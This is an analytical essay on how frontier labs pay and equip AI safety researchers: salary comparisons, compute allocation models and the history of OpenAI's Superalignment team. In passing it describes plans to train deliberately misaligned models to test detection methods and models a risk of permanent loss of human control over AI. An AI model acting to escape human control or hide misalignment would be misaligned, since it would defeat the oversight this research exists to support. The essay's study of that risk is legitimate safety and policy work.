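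Anthropic's job postings give some support to the idea that seniority explains the gap. Anthropic looks for "good research taste or senior technical experience" in its Universes applicants. For reinforcement learning it wants industry experience in machine-learning research, while for alignment it wants significant engineering or machine-learning experience but only some experience with research projects. However, none of these postings sets a minimum number of years, and the difference in wording seems too small to explain two pay ranges that barely overlap. The most likely explanation is a mix of seniority and a premium for the skill.

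How much a researcher would lose by choosing alignment also depends on where they fall in the two pay ranges. Someone at the bottom of both would lose $150,000 a year. Someone with a mid-range reinforcement-learning offer of $675,000 would probably be near the top of the alignment range, and would lose about $175,000. Someone with an $850,000 reinforcement-learning offer would lose at least $350,000.

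Anthropic also changed its wording. In early January it described its alignment and reinforcement-learning figures as "expected base compensation" and said that total pay might also include incentive compensation. By spring it was calling its figures the "annual compensation range". If the later figures include bonuses, part of the jump in reinforcement-learning pay wasn't a raise. The March comparison between the teams would still be fair, but some of the gap might be an old difference in bonuses that the January ranges left out.

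Equity could preserve the percentage gap or shrink it. If both teams get shares worth twice their salary each year, the midpoints become $1,275,000 and $2,025,000, so the gap is still 59% but triples in dollars. If everyone gets shares worth $500,000 a year, the totals are $925,000 and $1,175,000, and the gap falls to 27%. Anthropic doesn't publish its grants. In its April 2024 job listing *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, it told applicants that equity would be "a major component" of their pay and that they would learn the amount with their offer.

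OpenAI promises "generous equity" and performance-related bonuses for eligible employees, but it doesn't give amounts either. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that its stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, more than three times the top of its usual salary range for researchers. OpenAI's matching salaries therefore make up less than half of what its researchers earn. If bonuses reward contributions to the latest model, capabilities staff could earn much more than safety staff on the same base salary.

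The date a person joined may matter more than their team. If a company's valuation triples, so does the value of shares it has already granted, apart from any dilution. An alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023 could easily be richer than a reinforcement-learning researcher who joined in 2026. (Equity also affects the decision to leave, since OpenAI's exit agreements once put it at risk.)

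Anthropic's 2024 posting offered to match employees' donations of up to half of their equity grant three to one, a benefit that favours people with strong moral views. Someone with $1 million in shares who gave away half would direct $2 million to charity. Anthropic's 2026 postings still mention donation matching but give no ratio. The match doesn't depend on the team, so a researcher who wants to fund AI safety organisations could give more from the better-paid job.

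### How the range for the same job has moved

Anthropic has advertised its alignment science job since at least April 2024, with little change to the description. The ranges have changed a lot:

| Date | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $280,000–$600,000 | $440,000 |
| March 2025 | $280,000–$625,000 | $452,500 |
| January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 | $327,500 |
| March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 |
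| June 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 |

The lowest salary rose by 25% over the two years, but the midpoint was slightly lower in June 2026 than at the start. Anthropic probably stopped advertising several levels in one posting, and the narrow January range covered only one of them. That is more likely than a cut of more than a quarter in alignment pay in 2025, when competition for researchers was growing.

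The same thing happened in reverse with pretraining. In March 2025 Anthropic was offering up to $625,000 for alignment science, and in April the range in its *Research Engineer, Pre-training* was only $315,000 to $340,000. The midpoint for alignment was 38% higher. That wasn't good evidence of a safety premium, and today's midpoints are open to the same doubt, although the bottom of the reinforcement-learning range is at least as high as the most an alignment hire can get.

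OpenAI's salary ranges for safety jobs have moved in both directions. The range for *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Alignment* was $295,000 to $440,000 in December 2025, and the top had risen to $500,000 by November 2026. But the range for Pretraining Safety fell from $310,000 to $460,000 in October 2025 to $295,000 to $445,000 the next June. The range for *Researcher, Misalignment Research* was $380,000 to $460,000 in a 2025 New York posting, while the San Francisco version started at $295,000 the following April. By then OpenAI was also promising performance bonuses, which it hadn't mentioned in the New York posting. A lower range may therefore mean that OpenAI had moved some pay into bonuses, or that it was willing to hire more junior people.

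### Outside offers

Published pay ranges are least useful for estimating the pay of the researchers rival companies most want to hire. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few people in leadership roles were getting such offers.

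Meta mainly wanted people who had built the leading models. At the end of that month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sent staff a memo introducing eleven hires for a new superintelligence lab, most of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He credited them with work on pretraining, reasoning, post-training, image and voice models, and running models efficiently, but none of them with safety research. Offers rarely become public, so some safety researchers may have received large ones too, especially those with strong reinforcement-learning skills. But there is little sign that anyone was bidding for safety expertise on the same scale.

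Outside offers can create pay differences in two ways. A company can match one person's offer, usually with equity or a bonus, without changing its salary ranges. The total pay of two researchers in the same range might then differ by millions of dollars. Or the company can raise pay for a whole group that it fears losing. OpenAI did something like this in August 2025, when, as The Verge reported, it gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. Safety staff therefore benefited from the bidding, although the largest awards went to the most sought-after researchers.

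Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that summer that the company wouldn't make individual counter-offers. It assigns each new hire a level and doesn't negotiate it, because he thinks bargaining is unfair. The company could still respond to competition by raising the pay range for a whole team, and it may have done so for reinforcement learning. Between January and March 2026, the midpoint of that team's range rose by 91%, compared with 30% for alignment science. The timing fits, but hiring more senior people or counting bonuses differently could also explain the increase.

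The gap could also be a compensating differential, meaning that Anthropic can pay less for alignment work because many researchers are keen to do it. The postings don't show whether this or competing offers cause the gap, and both may contribute.

### Where equal pay holds

Pay looks most similar at Google DeepMind, where safety and other researchers at the same level have nearly identical base pay ranges. It also seems similar for mid-level researchers at OpenAI choosing between safety and post-training or reinforcement learning. It looks less similar for researchers who could join OpenAI's architecture or pretraining-data teams, where the pay ceilings are $55,000 to $110,000 higher than for most comparable safety jobs.

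At Anthropic, pay for alignment and reinforcement learning jobs was roughly equal in January 2026, but it hasn't been since March. Pay may still be roughly equal for interpretability and some pretraining jobs. Salary ranges are almost no guide to pay for the few researchers at any lab who can attract offers worth many millions, and most of the offers that became public went to people known for capabilities work.

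The same choice can therefore suggest different motives at different labs. The posted salaries at OpenAI give a researcher little financial reason to move from alignment to reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, money could entirely explain the same move. But an Anthropic researcher who turns down a reinforcement-learning offer for an alignment one is probably giving up at least $150,000 a year, which is much stronger evidence of what they care about than a choice between equal salaries.

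## How much compute do safety teams get, and how does that affect the choice?

Two jobs with the same salary can come with very different amounts of compute, which limits how many ideas a researcher can test and how large a model they can test them on.

Suppose an alignment researcher wants to compare 100 ways of training a model to admit its mistakes, and each trial takes 64 chips for a day. The comparison takes 10 days with 640 chips and 25 days with 256. Scarce compute can also weaken the paper by limiting the researcher to small models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on the flagship. Colleagues will want to see the method work on the flagship before they adopt it, and outside readers may have the same doubt.

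Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which a lab's software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, a lab with the same staff but 40% as much compute would make about a third less progress. The formula describes whole labs, so it is only a rough guide to one team.

Compute may also matter more than it did two years ago, because AI agents now write much of the code. The evaluation group METR studied this at Anthropic. One researcher there felt "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model. But METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next year, according to the same summary. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October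 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The quote is also about AI research in general, so it doesn't show whether safety researchers at Anthropic wait longer for chips than others do.

### How a lab divides its chips

A lab's customers, capabilities researchers and safety researchers all draw on the same supply of compute. Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in its filing to go public, and told investors that demand had historically exceeded capacity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), quotes both statements and collects the public estimates of how labs divide their chips.

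OpenAI put about three quarters of its 2024 compute spending into research and development. In 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic put about 60% of its compute spending into research in 2025. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% went to something other than paying customers, but that includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share was lower. These figures come from financial accounts and press reports, which are fairly good evidence on the broad split, but none of them separates safety research from capabilities research.

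When chips are scarce, a lab can easily estimate what it gives up by assigning them to safety. Suppose a safety team asks for 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a month. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per chip-hour in 2024, so the request would cost $1.4 million at that rate. Prices have risen since, by around 30% in the first months of 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the lab normally keeps half of its revenue after paying for chips, customers would have paid about $2.8 million for the same month of computing. Managers can see that loss in the accounts, or count the days by which a training run is delayed. Nobody can put a comparable figure on the value of the safety team's findings, so the team is at a disadvantage in any argument about returns.

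### Who should pay for more safety compute?

Gan's paper is about which users of a lab's chips should give some up if the lab, or a regulator, wants more safety research. It starts from a lab that uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan assumed this split rather than measuring it, and used published figures only as a rough check.

The model covers the period between AI that can do a programmer's job and AI that outperforms top human experts. With the starting split of compute, this period lasts 18 months, and the lab's total compute doubles every six months. The speed of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets, so halving its share slows it to 71% of its former speed. The period then lasts about 22 months, because the lab's growing compute makes up for some of the slowdown.

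Safety research has weaker returns to compute:

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

When safety teams get 5% of a lab's compute, the lab's speed of learning is 1. Half of that speed needs no dedicated compute, because the lab also learns by studying models it has already released. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates and lowers the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. With no change to the split, that chance is 75%, a number Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also ran the model at 25%. A regulator tries to reduce the risk, but customers can lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have had over the 18 months, and no advance in capabilities can arrive more than a year late.

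If the extra compute comes from customers and the shares stay constant over time, the regulator can raise safety to 14.8% of compute, which leaves customers with 35.2% and lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. The risk falls further, to 51%, if the lab does most of the extra safety work early, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. Safety then starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5% halfway through.

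Whether safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research depends on how many of the research chips customers can use once development ends. If customers can use them all, finishing late deprives them of a lot of service, so it's better to take the safety compute from customers now. If the chips would sit idle, customers lose little from a delay, and capabilities research should give up some of its share. Under Gan's other assumptions, the answer changes when customers could use about 64% of the compute afterwards.

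The answer also depends on the starting split. If capabilities research takes more than about 64% of compute, each percentage point taken from it causes a shorter delay, and the compute should come from research regardless of how much customers could use later. Anthropic's 73%, from its 2026 accounts, is above that cutoff, so slowing capabilities work is the better option under the model. But the 73% includes free users, so Gan can't rule out a research share below the cutoff.

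I wouldn't rely on any of the percentages. The risk figures are one group's judgments, the two square roots are assumptions, and the lab in the model obeys the regulator and has no interests of its own. But the model helps explain why safety compute is contentious inside a company, since someone has to give up chips even under a regulator who cares only about avoiding catastrophe.

### What a small share means for one researcher

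Gan's model doesn't include the number of researchers, but a person choosing a team cares more about how much compute they can use themselves than about the team's share. If a lab with Gan's split had 1,000 capabilities researchers sharing 50% of the compute and 100 safety researchers sharing 5%, each researcher would get 0.05%. The safety researchers would be no worse off individually, even though their team had a tenth as much compute.

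If the lab then hires another 150 safety researchers without changing each team's share of compute, each of the 250 gets 0.02%, two-fifths of what a capabilities researcher gets. Hiring without adding chips can make safety work less attractive, even though outsiders would see a growing safety team as a good sign.

A small share of a lab's compute can still be a lot. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At a lab spending $40 billion a year, 0.05% is $20 million and 0.02% is $8 million. An Anthropic fellow's compute budget works out to about $180,000 a year.

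These averages overstate how much compute capabilities researchers have for their own experiments, because part of the capabilities share goes into the final training runs of flagship models, which no individual researcher controls. If those runs took 10 of the 50 percentage points, each capabilities researcher would have 0.04% left for experiments, less than a safety researcher on the 100-person team. But a pretraining researcher can learn from the flagship run, while a safety researcher may only get to study the finished model.

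### What the labs have disclosed

Anthropic seems to be the only frontier lab that has published a figure for its safety compute. It published the figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company chose to track compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

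Anthropic's disclosed 6% is a share of research compute, while the 5% Gan assumed is a share of all compute. Gan assumed that 55% of all compute goes to research, including the 5% for safety, so safety would get about 9% of research compute. Anthropic's disclosed share is about a third lower than that.

How much of the 6% each safety researcher gets depends on how many of Anthropic's researchers work on safety, which the company doesn't publish. The table shows the compute per safety researcher for several possible headcounts.

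| Safety researchers as a share of all researchers | Compute per safety researcher, relative to a capabilities researcher |
|---|---|
| 3% | 2.1 times as much |
| 6% | the same |
| 10% | 57% as much |
| 20% | 26% as much |

Safety's share of researchers is probably well above its share of all employees, which Parmy Olson put at 3.4%. At Anthropic, which has a reputation for safety, it could easily be above 10%. If so, the average safety researcher there has noticeably less compute than the average capabilities researcher, though safety's total is still large. If research takes 60% of a $40 billion annual budget, 6% of the research portion is about $1.4 billion.

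The evidence for the 6% figure is thin. It covers one week, and a big training run that week would have lowered the safety share. It also relies on Anthropic's best-effort labels for which work counts as safety, which is hard to judge because alignment and product research overlap so much at the company.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published anything comparable. OpenAI's best-known number is its 2023 pledge to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured, but a pledge doesn't show how much the team used. When the team's co-leader resigned in 2024, he complained that it had struggled for compute.

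In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a hypothetical example of the report they want every lab to publish. It allocates 64% of compute to capabilities research, 19% to customers, 4% to other research and 4% to the classifiers that screen for misuse, with 7% idle. The 4% for other research is about 6% of the research total, so Larsen and Dean may have had Anthropic's disclosure in mind. Counting the misuse classifiers as safety work would double the safety share, so the definition of safety work matters a lot.

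### Does safety work need much compute?

Anthropic has responded to worries about the 6% by saying that safety research usually uses far less compute than frontier training, so the share doesn't measure the company's total safety effort, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The argument has some merit. Designing an evaluation, reading transcripts for signs of deception or writing a safety argument depends more on thought than on compute, and a fellow can finish a useful project on $60,000 of compute.

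But comparing safety teams' compute with frontier training makes the lab look better than it should, because most capabilities experiments also use less compute than training a flagship model. It is better to compare alignment researchers with post-training researchers, who use similar methods. Both need many runs to tell a real improvement from luck.

Some interpretability work could use very large amounts of compute. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers broke the activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. They thought that finding all of them would take much more compute than training the model had. The team's shift to nearer-term projects may have reduced its need for compute.

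A safety team's low compute use also doesn't prove that it needs little. Researchers who expect to get few chips will plan projects that need few, and those who want to train large models will tend to join another team. After a few years the safety team consists mostly of people whose work needs little compute, and its small requests look like evidence that safety research never needed much. Someone outside the lab can't distinguish this team from one that has all the compute it wants.

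Compute probably affects the choice most for people whose research could go to either side. For a reinforcement-learning specialist, having 40% as much compute might mean a third less progress, which could matter more than a modest difference in salary. The compute gap may hardly matter to someone who designs evaluations. There don't seem to be any public data on how many researchers have changed teams to get more chips.

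### Guaranteed shares and case-by-case requests

A lab can give its safety team a fixed share of compute or have the team request chips for each project. Requests let managers send compute to the most promising work, so a safety team with a strong idea could get more than a fixed share would give it. A fixed share can also leave chips idle when the team has nothing ready to run.

When safety teams have to request compute, their projects compete with product launches, which have deadlines and bring in revenue. Suppose a project needs the same chips for four months, and each month there's an 80% chance that the lab lets the team keep them. The chance of finishing without interruption is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A researcher who knows this will avoid long projects, or avoid the team. Guaranteed compute helps them even if it doesn't raise the average amount they get.

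Gan's results give some support to compute guarantees. The paper tests 13 versions of how safety research might work and measures how much risk a regulator adds by committing to a constant share before learning which version is true. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, the added risk is at most 0.15 percentage points under the 11.5% limit on lost service. In the other three it can reach 5.9 points, because safety work that also speeds up capabilities reduces service less than the regulator expected, so the lab could have done more of it. A constant share still isn't the best rule, since it leaves the risk at 58%, compared with 51% when safety compute comes early.

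Advocates have proposed guaranteeing safety teams various shares of compute. The LessWrong user ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants labs to commit 25% of their compute to safety once their models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is based on the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes into safety. It is a reasonable opening bid in a negotiation but weak evidence of how much compute AI safety researchers could use well.

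The wording of a compute guarantee can matter more than its size, because a fixed number of chips becomes a smaller share of the total as a lab adds more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a fifth of the chips it had at the start would have been about 1.2% of the total two years later. Promising a percentage of the growing total avoids this problem.

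Any percentage also needs a definition of safety work, and each definition can be evaded in its own way. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss a real capabilities project. Larsen and Dean likewise count any work with capability benefits as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Under rules that strict, much of alignment teams' reinforcement learning work might not count toward the safety share, so the guarantee would not help the researchers doing it. A looser rule would let a lab meet its target by relabelling product research as safety work.

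Labs could guarantee a safety team a minimum amount of compute, let it request more, and return its unused chips to the common pool. This would keep most of the advantages of both systems, protecting long projects without leaving much hardware idle. The minimum would have to grow with the team's headcount, or each new hire would reduce each researcher's share.

Candidates would also need a way to check how much compute safety teams get. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that labs should regularly report how much compute goes to capabilities research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors should verify the reports. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures such as its 6% figure. For now, someone considering a safety offer has to ask the team's current members how long they wait for chips.

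## What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team?

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a guaranteed amount of compute when it launched the team in July 2023. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

The public evidence on this team is better than on most safety teams, but it's uneven. OpenAI published its plans in detail, while the account of what went wrong comes mainly from people who had left and one magazine investigation with anonymous sources. Witnesses in a 2026 trial also testified under oath about the company's leaders, though little of their testimony concerned the team's chips.

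### The promise

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, explained why they wanted a new team. Labs mostly aligned models using people's judgments of which answers were good. Sutskever and Leike expected this method to fail eventually because people can't reliably judge the work of an AI much smarter than they are. They thought such an AI could arrive within the decade.

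The team planned to have AI do much of the research. It would build a system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on "vast amounts of compute" to help align more powerful systems. To train that system, the researchers would use AI models to help people judge answers on hard tasks, and study how far training on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. They would search automatically for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the network. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them. Sutskever and Leike set a four-year deadline, which ends in July 2027.

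OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined, along with researchers from other teams. OpenAI also appealed to machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment, telling them "this is your time to make the switch!" The compute pledge removed a large drawback for capabilities researchers who were interested in alignment but expected to get few chips for it. Some of those who joined probably gave the pledge a lot of weight, though they had no way to check that OpenAI would keep it.

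### The board crisis and the December paper

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, had helped organise the firing. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever apologised and left the board. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, reported that Sutskever never went back to work and had no part in directing the team after that November.

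Sutskever's account of the crisis is mostly about honesty and management rather than safety. He gave it under oath in October 2025, for a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another cofounder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. His distrust therefore began by 2022, before the team existed, so the team's shortage of compute can't have started it.

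Sutskever also testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way. He was badly wrong, and he lost most of his influence in the company as a result.

A few weeks later the team published its best-known paper, which tested a small version of the team's problem. A weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, stood in for the human supervisor, and GPT-4 for the smarter AI. The weak model labelled answers to a set of tasks, making plenty of mistakes, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels to see whether it would just copy the mistakes.

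Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and GPT-4 would get 90% if it trained on correct labels. If GPT-4 gets 80% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered two thirds of the gap. In the paper, GPT-4 did much better than the weak model on language tasks, and came close to GPT-3.5's level when the researchers also rewarded it for sticking to answers it was confident about. The approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a skill that alignment training relies on heavily.

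The paper shows that the team had enough compute to experiment on the company's best released model, but according to one of Kahn's sources, it didn't have enough for its more ambitious ideas.

### The breakup

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. On 15 May Leike posted "I resigned", and two days later he explained why in a series of posts. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes the start of the thread, where Leike said he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's "core priorities", until they reached a "breaking point".

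Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months, sometimes "struggling for compute". Sutskever's farewell was much warmer. He was "confident" that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), according to Fortune (2024).

OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to WIRED reporting cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*.

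OpenAI said it had begun moving the team's work into its other research groups "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the breakup wasn't just a response to losing both leaders and may have been one of the reasons Leike left.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a joint post. They thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, strong security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus on testing the models it was building and do less theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones.

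There is a reasonable case for organising safety research this way. An alignment researcher on a post-training team can try a method in a training run the lab is paying for anyway, and the method is more likely to reach the finished product. Capabilities researchers are also less likely to treat safety as another department's job. However, the alignment researcher reports to a manager whose main goal is a better model. Research that might produce results only after several years has no budget of its own, so its supporters have to defend it project by project.

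OpenAI later closed two smaller groups in the same way, moving their staff or work into other teams, as *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* report. But it doesn't seem to have settled on this approach, since by the end of 2025 it was again hiring for a dedicated alignment team.

### How much compute did the team get?

OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects the budget hadn't covered. About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that its budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.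 McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

The only public estimate of the team's actual share of compute is 1% to 2%. It comes from an investigation The New Yorker published in April 2026, as summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. It's unclear from the summary whether this is a share of all the compute OpenAI was using at the time or of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The estimate is consistent with what Kahn's sources described, but it's too imprecise for fine comparisons.

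Saunders (2024), who had worked at OpenAI for three years, gave the US Senate a similar account under his own name in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. He described the Superalignment team's task in the first person and said its leaders and many key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

Leike, Saunders and Kahn's sources agree, but they aren't fully independent, because members of a small team share grievances and some of the anonymous sources may also have spoken publicly. Still, Kahn's sources risked their jobs or equity by talking, and OpenAI has never published figures that contradict them. The team very likely got far less than 20%.

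For illustration, suppose OpenAI divided all its compute among 250 researchers, 25 of them on the Superalignment team. If the team got 20% of the compute, each member would have had more than twice as much as a researcher elsewhere in the company. If it got 2%, each would have had less than a fifth as much. Despite the pledge, the team's members may have been among the researchers with the least compute at OpenAI.

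The example also suggests why the pledge was hard to keep. Giving the best resources to 25 people would have annoyed the other 225, whose managers attended the same budget discussions.

### What the 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% to 2% at first and most of the total in the final year. In the table, 100 units is a year of computing on all the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

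| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The team broke up before the end of year 1. A 1% to 2% share of the compute would be at most a tenth of what the team was due by then if OpenAI had promised 20% every year, and well under half if it had promised 5% every year. It would be roughly on schedule if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute at the end. On that reading, which favours OpenAI most, it could have given the team almost nothing for its whole existence without breaking its promise.

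Waiting also greatly reduces the share of OpenAI's compute needed to keep the promise. After the 17-fold growth that Epoch AI estimated, the 14 units due in the final year, which began in July 2026, would be less than 1% of what OpenAI can now run in a year.

Spending most of the compute at the end would fit the team's plan on paper, because the researchers expected to need vast amounts of it after building an automated alignment researcher, and in 2023 they were far from having one. But they were already asking for more chips than they got, so they clearly didn't think the work could wait.

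In the summer of 2024, a group of senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its 20% pledge (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it would, over multiple years, and Altman repeated this online the next day, NDTV reported. Kwon also disputed that the pledge was for one team, writing that OpenAI had always intended it for safety efforts across the company.

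The original wording gives OpenAI some support. OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and expected many other teams to contribute. But it also described this work as additional to its efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer, so counting ordinary product safety toward the 20% would contradict the original wording. There's also no sign that other teams were spending the missing compute on superintelligence alignment.

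Kwon's letter did not clarify how much computing power OpenAI had promised. NDTV described the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, which most readers would take to mean a fifth of everything the company has. A fifth of the chips secured by July 2023 is far less.

### What witnesses said under oath

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026, but the court never decided whether OpenAI had neglected its mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). After three weeks, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge threw out the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

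Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to a WIRED story republished as AI News' *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2026). He also said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). This criticism is hard to reconcile with the confidence he expressed in his farewell post. But the post is weak evidence that he was satisfied, because he held equity in OpenAI when he wrote it, and the company's exit agreements threatened the equity of people who criticised it. His testimony isn't neutral either, since he now runs a competitor, although he still owns a stake in OpenAI that has gained value.

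Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared one model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board, which reviews new models before release (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If she is right, at least one safety process mattered less to Altman than a launch. But a company could rush a product review and still fund long-term research generously.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different safety team, testified that OpenAI had moved its focus from research to products. Under questioning from the company's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own AI company, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her account of this shift fits Leike's complaint and would also explain why long-term research of any kind lost chips.

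### Why did the team run short?

OpenAI's leaders may have given the team's work a low priority. The small budget, the refused requests and Leike's statement that he and the leadership disagreed about priorities all support this view. One of Kahn's sources said the team had compute problems from its first days, when Sutskever was still a powerful chief scientist and the pledge was only weeks old. This counts against any explanation that starts with the board crisis.

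A comparison with other teams is missing. OpenAI was so short of chips in late 2023 that it paused new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions that November. The refusals are much stronger evidence about how OpenAI treated safety work if McGrew approved most flex requests from pretraining and post-training researchers than if he turned down four out of five from everyone. Kahn's sources knew the Superalignment team and may not have known how often other teams were refused. Still, a guaranteed share is supposed to protect a team during a general shortage, and the Superalignment team's guarantee didn't.

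Others blame the loss of Sutskever's influence. Five of Kahn's sources said that access to compute got worse after the board crisis, and sources described Sutskever as the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. Leike also dated the worst of the trouble to the "past few months". The source who said the problems were there from the start could also be right. The team could have begun with far less than 20% because it was a low priority, then lost some of that after November because Sutskever had lost influence.

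The two explanations are connected. If a team's budget depends on one cofounder's standing, the other leaders didn't support it much. Sutskever's standing may also have started to slip before the crisis. In his memo, he complained that Altman was undermining him and setting him against Jakub Pachocki, who later replaced him as chief scientist.

Revenge for the attempt to remove Altman is a less convincing motive for the refusals. Kahn's sources connected the refusals with two executives, Murati and McGrew, whom Sutskever had trusted as sources on Altman. Sutskever testified that Murati had given him most of the screenshots in his memo, and that he had suggested the board talk to McGrew. The two executives had little obvious reason to punish his team.

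The vague pledge explains why the team couldn't do much about the shortage. If OpenAI had promised 5 units by July 2024, Leike could have pointed to the missing chips at each quarterly meeting, and a journalist could have asked about them. Since nobody had defined the 20%, the leadership could refuse every request and still say it was keeping its word. The vagueness gave no one a reason to withhold chips, so it can only have made the shortage easier to get away with. There seems to be no evidence that OpenAI left the wording unclear on purpose.

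The last explanation is that the company's leaders and the team disagreed over research method. Altman and Brockman's emphasis on testing current models suggests that they doubted the value of working on superintelligence in isolation, and spreading the team's researchers among other teams fits that view. Leaders who thought this way could have refused the team's requests while still caring a lot about safety.

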